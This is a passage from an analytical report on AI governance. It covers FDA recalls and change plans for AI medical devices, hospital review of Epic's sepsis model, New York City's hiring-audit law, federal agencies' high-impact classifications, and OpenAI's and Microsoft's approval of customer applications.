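In a recall, a maker removes or corrects a product that breaks FDA rules, usually because it is defective or a risk to health. Often the maker repairs the product, for instance with a software fix, and hospitals keep using it. Two teams have used nearly the same list of devices to look for features that make a recall more likely.

| | Lee and colleagues (2025) | Ren and colleagues (2026) |
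|---|---|---|
| AI devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Devices with a recall | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43.4% of recalls within a year of clearance | Median of 458 days from approval to recall |
| Strongest link | Publicly traded maker: 5.9 times the odds | Software combined with hardware: 4.5 times the rate |

The teams used different cut-off dates and different methods for matching products to recall notices, so even the number of recalled devices depends on each team's choices.

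In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) counted 182 recalls, with some devices recalled more than once. They reported that the share of recalls that came within a year was about double the share for 510(k) devices in general. That comparison is not quite fair, because many AI devices were so new that any recall had to be early. But they also estimated the share of devices that remain free of recalls over time, accounting for how long each had been on sale. By that estimate, 3.4% of devices had a first recall in their first year, another 3.1% over the next two years and 1.7% over the two after that, so the risk does seem to be highest at the start.

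Early recalls suggest that the faults were there when the FDA cleared the device, and the recorded causes fit this explanation. Of the 182 recalls, 109 involved errors in diagnosis or measurement and 44 involved delays or loss of function, while only two were in the category of changes made after release. Chen, Teng and colleagues analysed 162 recalls in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, using the FDA's list of root causes. Software design caused 68 of them (42%), and later changes to software caused seven (4%). The makers were still investigating another 37.

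Recalls can miss drift, so they don't show that it is rare. They work well for finding defective products, but a tool that performs worse because a hospital's patients have changed may have no defect to correct. Lee and colleagues also could not include software updates that makers did not label as recalls, and a maker could quietly fix a problem through such an update.

Missing evidence is the most interesting possible cause because regulators could do something about it. In Lee and colleagues' analysis, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. Testing on patients' data might have caught the faults. Alternatively, makers who publish validation studies may be more careful in general, in which case requiring every maker to run a study would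 help less than we would expect from that figure.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar difference in the raw numbers. Makers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The difference shrank when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year if it had no study and 3.7% if it had one, with heavily overlapping ranges of uncertainty. Devices whose files did not mention whether there had been a study had a recall rate 1.39 times as high as devices with one, but the uncertainty interval of 0.84 to 3.52 includes 1, which would mean no difference. The statistical method is designed to shrink weak associations, which may partly explain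 why the differences were smaller after adjustment.

Hardware probably explains some of it too. Makers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combine software with equipment, such as scanners, but only 2.1% of those that are purely software. A scanner can fail in many ways that have nothing to do with AI. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this, and it could also affect their finding about company ownership. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch too soon. Large companies may also be better at noticing and reporting faults, and may sell more complicated equipment to more hospitals, whereas a small company is unlikely to recall a product that hardly anyone uses.

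These findings cannot settle whether 510(k) is more dangerous than the other routes, because 877 of the 903 devices came through 510(k) and only 22 through De Novo (Hayes, 2025, *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*). With 22 devices, a single recall changes the rate by 4.5 percentage points, almost as much as the recall rate for the full list. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that the recalled devices resembled the approved ones, with most coming from radiology and 510(k), as one would expect if the route made little difference.

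Larger numbers would not solve the problem, because the FDA does not assign devices to routes at random. The riskiest devices go through premarket approval, and the newest kinds go through De Novo. If devices with premarket approval had more recalls, the cause might be the danger of the devices, closer monitoring afterwards, or both. A fair comparison would need similar devices that took different routes, but the rules are largely meant to send similar devices through the same route.

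The case for earlier testing does not depend on comparing routes. Lee and colleagues recommend either requiring studies on new patients before clearance or issuing clearances that lapse unless the maker produces confirming data. Co-author Tinglong Dai told Healthcare Dive that the FDA could revoke a clearance after five years if there was no public evidence that the device worked. The Corps' nationwide permits already expire after five years. But because so many recalls come in the first year, a five-year limit would be more useful for removing ineffective devices than for catching early faults.

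### Approving changes before they happen

When a maker changes a cleared device, it must decide whether the change needs a new 510(k). In its clearance letters, the FDA refers makers to guidance on that decision and reminds them that they must review, approve and document design changes even when no submission is needed. Researchers can see only the changes that makers submit. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024), for instance, treats a new AI clearance as an update if its predicate is an AI device of the same type from the same maker.

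Since AI developers often want to retrain their models, the FDA now lets them ask for approval of future changes in advance. They do this by submitting a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes, how the developer will make and test them, and their likely effects on safety and performance. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the developer can then make those changes without another submission. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024.

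Suppose a company sells software that finds fractures on X-rays. Its plan might cover retraining the model on images from new X-ray machines, provided each new version detects at least as many fractures as the old one on a fixed set of test images. The company can release a version that passes, but if a version fails, it has to keep the old one or go back to the FDA. Teaching the software to find collapsed lungs would change its intended use and require a new submission, however well it performed.

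Such a plan is a small category approval inside an individual one, because it permits a class of versions that nobody at the FDA has seen. Unlike most providers that plan changes under the EU AI Act, the maker cannot approve its own plan. American law also prevents these plans from adding to predicate creep, because a later device may use as its predicate only the version that the FDA reviewed, not one that the maker changed under the plan.

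Few devices have a plan so far. Plans appeared in the summaries of 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%). IntuitionLabs cites an industry count of 30 out of 295 for 2025 (10.2%). The fall may not be real, because the two counts come from different sources and the FDA keeps adding older decisions to its list. The September 2026 version of the list has 235 decisions for 2024 and 335 for 2025.

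*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* suggests that makers are unsure how to write the plans. Some may also not want to retrain a model that works, or may think their changes are too small to need a submission. It is too early to tell whether devices with plans are safer, because the recall studies end in 2024, before makers could have used the plans much. Whether they are safer probably depends on how narrow the plans are. Regulators in the US, Canada and Britain have agreed that a plan should be "focused and bounded", but the maker proposes the boundary.

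### Wording that takes software outside device law

The FDA does not review some health software because the law does not count it as a device. Congress excluded several kinds in 2016, including administrative software, software that encourages a healthy lifestyle without claims about disease, and some software that supports clinicians' decisions.

Decision-support software must meet several conditions to avoid being classed as a medical device. It must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let clinicians see the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software. Makers would find it hard to avoid the condition about images through careful wording. EchoGo Pro analyses ultrasound scans, so it would be a device however its maker described it. It is harder to judge whether a clinician can really check a recommendation, and the experiments on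 oversight give reason to doubt that clinicians who can check will do so.

In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on decision-support and wellness products. The agency had previously treated decision-support software as a device if the software gave one specific recommendation instead of several options. It now does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This removes an incentive to add pointless alternatives, but a clinician may now see a single answer from a product that the FDA has never examined.

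The wellness guidance gives makers more freedom in how they describe their products. In July 2025 the FDA warned WHOOP, which makes a fitness wristband, that its blood pressure feature was an unauthorised medical device. The company had presented the feature as a wellness tool, but the FDA replied that estimating blood pressure is closely tied to diagnosing high or low blood pressure. Under the 2026 guidance, some non-invasive products can estimate blood pressure for wellness purposes if, among other conditions, their makers do not offer them for diagnosing or treating disease.

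A wristband might therefore count as a medical device or not depending on what its maker claims, even if it shows the same number. That number could be wrong in the same way in both cases, and it might equally reassure a user with untreated high blood pressure. The FDA's conditions exclude the riskiest claims, but they cannot control what people infer from a reading.

Makers sometimes get a device cleared for a narrow purpose and then market it for a wider one. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* cites a review in which marketing for nearly a fifth of AI devices described capabilities outside the cleared uses.

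Exclusions also make recall data harder to interpret. If low-risk software is excluded, the recall rate among the remaining devices could rise even though none of them has become more dangerous. A harmful product that qualifies as wellness software will not appear in the recall studies.

### When hospitals decide for themselves

A hospital can review software whether or not the FDA has. The best-known example used to argue for such reviews is a tool that Epic built into its record system to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals were using the tool, which had no FDA clearance, before outside researchers had tested it thoroughly.

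In 2021 Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model based on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital. The model scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while Epic reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83 in its documents. At the alert level the hospital used, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. It still raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis.

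The test covered only one hospital, so it could not by itself show whether the model was poor everywhere or just a poor fit for Michigan. If the model was poor everywhere, one good independent test would have been enough for every hospital, and having hundreds of committees repeat it would have been wasteful. If it suited some hospitals better than others, each needed its own results. Lyons and colleagues later tested the model at nine hospitals in a single American network and found that its performance varied, which supports local testing. Epic has since released a new version that hospitals can train on their own patients' data.

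Some hospitals have too few sepsis cases to run an informative test. About 6.6% of the stays in Michigan involved sepsis. To measure the share of cases a model catches to within five percentage points, a hospital would need about 340 patients with sepsis, or roughly 5,000 stays at that rate. A large hospital might find that many in a few weeks of old records, but a small rural one could need more than a year's worth. If the vendor updated the model in the meantime, the result would describe a version the hospital no longer used.

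Small hospitals could pool their data to learn how the model performs on average across the group. This is better than relying on the vendor's figures, but the average could still hide a hospital where the model works badly. The hospitals could also test first for large failures, which need fewer patients to detect. A model that misses two-thirds of sepsis cases would look bad after only 50.

Many hospitals do not test the predictive models they use. Nong and colleagues reported in 2025 that 65% of American hospitals in a 2023 national survey used such models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked it for bias. Hospitals reported this information themselves, and a hospital that had tested only one of its ten models could answer yes. A policy that leaves approval to hospitals will therefore produce careful individual review in some places and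 almost none in others.

Hospitals also publish little about what their AI committees decide, though Stanford Health Care is a partial exception. Callahan and colleagues reported in 2024 that its staff assess whether a tool is fair, useful and reliable, partly by estimating how many patients it would help and whether the hospital could afford to maintain it. Of the six tools whose assessments they described, two had moved on to planning and implementation. The other four may not have been refused, since a tool may be waiting for money or staff. Six assessments also provide little evidence of how a committee would cope with sixty.

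To judge whether such committees are worth having, we would need to know how many proposals they received, how many they refused or changed, how long each review took and how often they rechecked approved projects. A committee that refuses nothing may be a formality, or its questions may still lead departments to withdraw or improve bad proposals. It is hard to tell which without a record of what applicants changed.

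Abulibdeh and colleagues recommend that hospitals keep AI formularies, according to the medical information service epocrates. A drug formulary lists the medicines that a hospital's doctors may prescribe. An AI formulary would list the tools that had met local standards and track their performance after deployment. Departments would not each have to repeat the same review, though a ward with unusual patients would still need its own check.

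Formularies would also make re-review easier to organise. If each entry recorded the version of the tool, the wards that use it and the results of the local test, the hospital would know what to test again when the vendor announced an update. It would still have to watch for changes in how doctors use the tool.

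## What audits show when organisations classify their own systems

A medical device maker usually has to persuade an FDA reviewer that its product belongs in a category. Employers in New York City and US federal agencies mostly decide for themselves whether stricter rules apply to their AI tools. Researchers, journalists and government auditors who checked some of those decisions often could not tell whether an organisation had broken the rules or lawfully decided that they did not apply.

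### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that scores, classifies or recommends people for a job or promotion. Since July 2023, employers using such a tool for a job in the city have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance. Fines start at $500 for a first violation (Langley, 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*).

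The audit compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it advances 50% of men and 40% of women, its impact ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, though lawyers in discrimination cases often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city also leaves much to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

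An employer needs an audit only if it uses the tool to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules define this narrowly as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

Suppose a recruiter sees a score for each applicant next to the CV and a writing sample, and company policy gives the three equal weight. The employer needs no audit because the score counts for no more than the other factors. But if the recruiter interviews only people who score above 75, the score determines who gets an interview, whatever the policy says. An outsider could notice this only by comparing the scores with the list of people interviewed.

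The employer makes this judgment itself, with what *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls "unfettered discretion". Unlike a provider that uses the EU AI Act's exemption, an employer that considers its tool outside the law does not have to publish or register that decision.

### What a missing audit means

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents as job applicants might. Of the 391 employers they checked, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice to candidates.

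An employer with no audit online may be breaking the law, but it may also use no hiring software, or use software that it has decided, perhaps correctly, does not substantially assist its recruiters. The investigators could not distinguish these cases from outside, a problem that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The share of covered employers in the sample that had posted an audit could therefore be anywhere from under 5%, if the law covered all 373 employers without one, to 100%, if it covered none of them. A larger study using the same method could not distinguish these cases either.

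This ambiguity limits the study, but it also shows a problem with the law, because a city that cannot tell a lawful exemption from a violation does not know whom to fine or whether the law is working. Employers who post an audit also risk criticism that those who post nothing avoid.

Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported impact ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may score that well, but an employer with a poor result could also stop using the tool or decide that the law doesn't cover it, leaving only the good results public. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to how hiring tools perform in general.

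The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, Langley reports.

The 17 potential violations are better evidence about the city's checks than about evasion by employers, since a company's website rarely shows how much weight its recruiters give a score. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). According to a Comptroller newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing.

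*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the city received only two complaints under Local Law 144 in two years, and that three of the auditors' 12 test calls reached the right place. A rejected applicant who never received a notice has little reason to suspect that software was involved. The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

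Neither the study nor the audit established that employers were gaming the rules. That would require evidence of what an employer knew when it decided its tool was exempt. Honest disagreement is likely, because careful lawyers could differ on whether a score outweighs the other factors. The evidence of neglect is strongest for the city, which missed problems that state auditors found in the same companies.

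The city could make silence easier to interpret by making a small change: requiring every employer that uses hiring software to name the software and explain any missing audit. An employer with neither an audit nor an explanation would then either have no such software or be breaking the law. Illinois has moved partly in this direction. Since January 2026, its law has required notices about AI in employment decisions and banned discriminatory uses, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026).

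### How federal agencies decide what is high-impact

Federal agencies face a similar question but must document more. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, sets their rules. Its memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services.

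OMB lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, screening applicants for federal jobs and deciding who receives benefits. An official who thinks a listed use is not high-impact can classify it that way by writing to the agency's chief AI officer. That officer can reverse the decision, and OMB can ask to see it, but nobody outside the agency has to agree.

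A use can stay in the category even when a person checks the output. But the official can still argue that the person decided mainly on other grounds. The presumption does little to prevent this because, under OMB's wording, it covers only AI that is a principal basis for a decision, and whether the AI was a principal basis is usually what is in dispute.

For each high-impact use, the agency must:

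- test the AI before deploying it
- write an impact assessment, have someone outside the project review it, and get an official to sign for the risk
- monitor the AI for harm and for changes in how people use it
- train the staff who operate it
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- offer people a human review and an appeal, where appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate

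In effect, agencies approve each use individually, though OMB encourages officials to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt these practices or stop using the AI.

The chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular application if following it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and recertify the waiver every year. Pilots are also exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them.

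### What the inventories record

Most agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, although the Defense Department and intelligence agencies are exempt. The 2025 inventory, the latest for the whole government, has 3,611 entries, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that agencies rated 445 of them (12.3%) high-impact. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies decided another 110 were not high-impact, although OMB's list presumes they are. Agencies therefore ruled out about one use for every four they rated high-impact.

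Agencies had retired about 9% of the uses in the inventory, but for various reasons. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the April deadline and got examples but no total. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to an earlier stage, and the State Department had retired one. The Labor Department had paused or ended any use that did not meet the standards, but gave no number.

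Waivers were rare. The Energy Department waived independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but it had also classified that tool as not high-impact, so the tool should not have needed a waiver. An agency that can classify a use as not high-impact has little reason to ask for a waiver, so the low number of waivers does not show that agencies found the required practices easy to follow.

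The inventory often has too little detail to show whether agencies followed the rules. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about safeguards. VA later completed those fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, so a blank entry does not always mean the safeguard is missing. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed monitoring as still in development and the independent review as unfinished.

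An agency's AI inventory can grow without the agency using more AI. NASA's grew from 18 entries in 2024 to 425 in 2025, mainly because the agency began reporting research projects it had previously left out. This is also partly why only a tiny share of its entries are high-impact.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined the AI inventory of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, in *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026). In June 2025 the IRS listed 126 active uses, 65 of them exempt from public reporting. GAO found quality problems in 62 entries across the whole inventory. It also found that some tools were missing, including several that help build criminal cases, so their uses could not be classified correctly.

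### Similar uses in different categories

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs its own hospitals, rated its AI scribe high-impact. It did not give that rating to two general chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, although clinicians also used them for patient notes. The department's inspector general criticised the difference in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

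The inspector general's team found 135 prompts on an internal channel where staff exchanged them, and 79 were clinical, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026). The prompts show that staff discussed clinical use openly, but not how common it was, because staff chose which prompts to share.

VA OIG reports that VA's leaders had compared the chatbots to search engines and stressed that users were responsible for what they did with them. The comparison is weak because the chatbots, unlike search engines, draft patient records. But VA accepted the recommendation to evaluate the chatbots as high-impact, so its earlier failure to do so looks more like a mistake than an attempt to avoid the rules.

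OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) makes it easy for agencies to overlook high-impact uses of AI. It lets them report 20 common uses of commercial software in bulk, because listing every instance would be "impracticable". One of the 20 is generating first drafts of documents, which could be read to include clinical notes. Agencies must still list high-impact uses separately, but they can do so only if they notice that staff are using an office tool in a high-impact way.

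The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rated just two of its nearly 450 uses high-impact. The share was 59% at the Department of Veterans Affairs, 36% at the Justice Department and 23% at the Department of Homeland Security, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*. HHS does different work from these departments, so the gap alone does not prove that it misclassified anything, but some of its entries are harder to explain. One planned tool would do "the first cut at scoring" essays from people applying for health-care scholarships, yet HHS did not even mark it as presumed high-impact.

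By contrast, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of Homeland Security, rated a tool that screened résumés as high-impact. OMB's list gives some basis for the difference, since it includes federal hiring but not scholarships. But OMB's general definition includes access to education, and in either case someone could miss out on an opportunity because of a low score.

Some evidence points to consistency. The current "high-impact" category replaced the Biden administration's separate labels for AI that affected rights or safety. Brookings matched entries from 2024 and 2025 and found that 175 uses with the old labels were now high-impact, 32 had lost their special status, and eight had gained it for the first time. Most of the labelled uses therefore kept their special status despite a change of definition and administration, although Brookings could match only about a thousand entries,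 which may not be typical.

### Gaming, disagreement and neglect

More than half of the 32 downgrades relied on the argument that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. But OMB's definition says "a principal basis", so a use can qualify even if the decision has other important grounds. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop that the language may confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She said it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would settle many disputes but bring many more uses into the category.

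Changes to an organisation's AI inventory can help distinguish confusion about classification from evasion. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compares two versions of the department's inventory. The table adds cases from HHS and the IRS.

| Case | What outsiders found | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Border agency's traveller identity tool | Downgraded without a reason, and safeguard entries deleted | Possible gaming, but a sound reason may exist |
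| ICE's licence plate reader | Moved back to "pilot" after months in operation, and safeguard entries deleted | Possible gaming, unless ICE really reduced its use |
| HHS tool for reports about children's safety | New entry no longer mentions prioritising reports | Either a safer design or a new description |
| IRS model for choosing whom to audit | Three uses under one entry | Honest disagreement |
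| Identity checks by an IRS contractor | Officials did not know the contractor used AI | Neglect |

The licence plate reader is the most suspicious of these cases because pilots are exempt from the required practices. To prove gaming, an investigator would need to show that ICE used the tool as widely as before, or find messages in which officials discussed avoiding the rules. The HHS case also depends on whether the software still ranks reports so that staff see the most urgent ones first. If it does, only the description of the use has changed.

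The IRS first used a model to select tax returns for research audits. Two other units then used it to find taxpayers who might owe money. GAO wanted separate entries because each use affects different taxpayers and could carry different risks. The IRS replied that all three uses had a similar goal. Merging uses can have the same effect as splitting a product into harmless parts, since one classification may cover a use that nobody assessed separately. This case does not look like gaming, though, because both sides argued openly about what counts as one use.

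The timing of a downgrade can also wrongly suggest that an agency is avoiding the rules. Around the April deadline, the Energy Department reclassified two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact, which freed them from the required practices. But a tool that helps staff write emails may never have belonged in the high-impact category. Similar software at VA became a concern because clinicians used it for patient notes.

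The evidence is clearest for neglect because officials often admit it. The IRS suspended its quality reviews in early 2025 after losing staff. The Small Business Administration published no AI inventory from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Errors can also go against an agency's interest. Nextgov/FCW's *DHS inventory of AI systems for cybersecurity is ‘not accurate’* (2024) reported that Homeland Security had once listed a cybersecurity tool that was not AI.

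### The case for self-classification

Defenders of self-classification can argue that checking every tool from outside would cost too much and take too long. If one review takes 40 hours, reviewing all 3,611 federal uses would take about 144,000 hours, or roughly 80 people working for a year. The government could afford that, but it might struggle to find 80 suitable reviewers, and useful projects would have to wait for review. New York City would first have to find out which employers use hiring software.

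The organisation also knows best how its staff use a tool. An outsider reading only Copilot's product description could not tell whether staff used it to draft emails or patient notes. Organisations do not always choose the lighter category. The VA put more than half of its uses in the stricter one, and Homeland Security moved an airport screening tool into it in the same revision in which it downgraded others.

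But this is a stronger argument against reviewing every use than against reviewing exemptions. Reviewing the 110 presumed high-impact uses that agencies exempted would take 4,400 hours at 40 hours each, about a year's work for two or three people. Reviewers could also check a random sample of entries that agencies never marked as presumed high-impact, since HHS's scholarship tool would not be among the 110.

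Such checks are possible in the federal system largely because agencies have to keep and publish records. The inventory names each use and marks those that were presumed high-impact but that the agency decided were not. Chief AI officers must track these decisions centrally, and agencies must publish a summary and justification of each one. OMB forbids agencies to withhold a use from the public inventory just to avoid embarrassment. In New York, researchers could count the audits that employers had posted, but had no record of when employers had decided that the law did not apply.

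Gaps in the federal records still make gaming hard to prove. Some agencies do not give each use a permanent identifier, so a renamed tool can look new. Homeland Security's deletions were visible only because someone had kept the earlier version. VA staff did not label notes written with the chatbots, so investigators who learned of an error in the software could not identify the patients whose records it might have affected.

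## How AI companies have approved what customers build

Employers and government agencies often classify their own AI tools, but the company that supplies the underlying model can also control who uses it and for what. OpenAI first reviewed every application that customers built on its language model GPT-3, then replaced the reviews with general rules and monitoring. In 2026, both OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic went back to approving applicants individually, this time for models unusually good at hacking.

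### Reviewing GPT-3 applications one by one

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020 through an API, an interface that lets a developer's software send text to the model and get text back. The company acknowledged that it could not predict everything people would do with the model, and it required a "production review" before an application went live. Reviewers asked how risky and open-ended the application was, who would use it, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse.

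According to Packt's *Going live*, part of a handbook for GPT-3 developers, an app counted as live and needed OpenAI's review once more than five people received the model's output, including the developer's colleagues. Anyone who went live without approval could lose access immediately. In a forum thread started by a developer called Cents, an OpenAI employee said the rule also covered an app that used GPT-3 only in the background, to identify musicians mentioned in a comment.

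OpenAI asked applicants to fill in a Pre-Launch Review Request covering the app's main use, its users, the maximum length of inputs and outputs, and safeguards such as content filters or human review. Applicants also had to submit a video of up to two minutes for each feature, showing how the app handled at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, a request for more information or a "turndown".

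The video gave reviewers some evidence of how the app behaved, which is more than the EU AI Act requires from a supplier that declares its hiring tool exempt. But the developer chose the inputs and made the recording.

OpenAI's guidelines also sorted uses into categories. Packt's *Exploring GPT-3* gives the example of an app that answered questions only from a file its developer had supplied. Such an app was "almost-always approvable", though OpenAI still decided each case. Reviewers were more cautious about open-ended apps, which let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. In February 2021, OpenAI made clear that it would not permit apps that generated tweets or Instagram posts.

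Developers soon noticed weak points in these categories. One developer in *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, a thread started by jkane, pointed out that an app might get around the limits on summarising text by storing the text as a document and asking GPT-3's question-answering service to summarise it. Others wanted OpenAI to publish examples of requests it had approved and refused. An employee replied that the company wanted to help people get approved and tried to explain refusals so that developers could change their products.

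### From review to monitoring

OpenAI dismantled this system in stages. In November 2021 OpenAI (2021) ended the waiting list for access to GPT-3 but kept the review of applications. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) dates the later steps:

- **25 October 2022:** developers still submitted their apps but could launch without waiting for approval, as long as they followed the policies
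- **9 November 2022:** developers no longer had to register their apps at all
- **15 February 2023:** OpenAI merged its rules about uses and its rules about content into one set of usage policies

From November 2022, most developers therefore had category approval. They could build anything the policies allowed, and they decided for themselves whether their app qualified.

OpenAI said it ended registration because it would monitor for violations instead, using both automated and manual methods. Workload may also have been a reason. By November 2021, tens of thousands of developers were using the API. If 20,000 of them had each submitted one app a year, reviewers would have had to decide on about 80 apps every working day. In the forum thread *New Open AI App Review Process*, one developer recalled "long delays" under the old system, despite the two-day target.

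Monitoring had already found problems that the review had not prevented. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), published while the review was still in force, reported that OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people or groups who tried to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malicious code, but it also found spam promoting dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. A trial showed that limiting the length of outputs, one of the things applicants had to report, had little effect on violations.

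These findings do not prove that the review failed. OpenAI did not report how many of the misusers had an approved app and how many were still experimenting, which required no review. Also, no one can count the harmful products that developers abandoned because they expected a refusal.

Review and monitoring also detect different things, as the table shows.

| Problem | What a reviewer can do before launch | What monitoring staff can do afterwards |
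|---|---|---|
| A developer openly plans a harmful product | Refuse it | Stop it once people are using it |
| Users misuse a harmless product | Ask what safeguards it has | Notice suspicious requests |
| The product changes after approval | Little, unless the developer reports the change | Notice that the requests have changed |
| Many small apps together produce a flood of spam | Little, because each app looks harmless | Count similar outputs across customers |
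| Harmless-looking text leads to a harmful decision | Ask what people do with the output | Usually nothing |

The last row covers tools like the hiring summariser discussed earlier, because the model's supplier sees the same text whether or not recruiters read the full applications.

The change also moved a risk from OpenAI to its customers. Developers in the forum thread liked the speed, but one worried about spending months on an app only to learn after launch that they had misunderstood the rules. Suppliers who classify their own systems under the EU AI Act run a similar risk.

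### What still needs approval

OpenAI kept individual approval for at least one kind of use. Its October 2025 policies prohibit national security or intelligence uses "without our review and approval". This works like a trigger in a general permit, but the customer has to recognise that it applies. A contractor that translates documents for a defence ministry might regard its app as ordinary translation software and never ask for approval.

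OpenAI sets conditions on other sensitive uses but doesn't require customers to get its approval. Customers may not automate high-stakes decisions in 13 areas, including employment, housing, credit and migration, without human review. They may not offer tailored legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The customer judges whether its human review is good enough, though in experiments people have often missed an algorithm's mistakes.

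OpenAI also lets customers do some of the monitoring. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) describes a dashboard, released in June 2026, that shows customers which requests OpenAI has blocked. A customer that attaches an identifier to each of its users can see who sent the blocked requests and remove those users before OpenAI acts against the whole app.

### Microsoft's reviews

Microsoft approves some customers individually and also reviews its own riskier projects. Under its Limited Access policy, customers who want certain facial recognition and synthetic voice services must apply and describe their intended use. The company's Sensitive Uses review covers AI that Microsoft develops or deploys. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* gives three reasons for sending a system to this review: it could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, injure them physically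 or psychologically, or restrict their human rights.

Smart Impression, a system that drafts the concluding section of a radiology report, went through the review. Reviewers worried that its drafts might include findings that appeared nowhere else in the report. The product team had practising radiologists help check each release for such errors. It also left the feature off by default and kept drafts out of a patient's record until a radiologist had approved them. The last safeguard works only if radiologists read the drafts carefully.

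Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 450 Sensitive Uses reviews between July 2025 and June 2026, and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. Staff who build custom systems for customers submitted about 30% of the Sensitive Uses cases, or roughly 135. A customer that builds a similar system on Microsoft's cloud without the company's help may never go through this review, even if the use is highly sensitive.

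The counts show how much work the reviewers do, but not how strict they are or how many projects Microsoft refuses. Microsoft claimed in 2023 to have declined to build and deploy some applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*.

Microsoft also warns customers about some uses without banning them. According to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, its teams identify "unsupported uses", which include foreseeable uses they did not design or test the system for. A careful buyer can learn from this which uses lack supporting evidence, but a customer determined to pursue one of them can ignore the warning.

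### A use Microsoft had not seen

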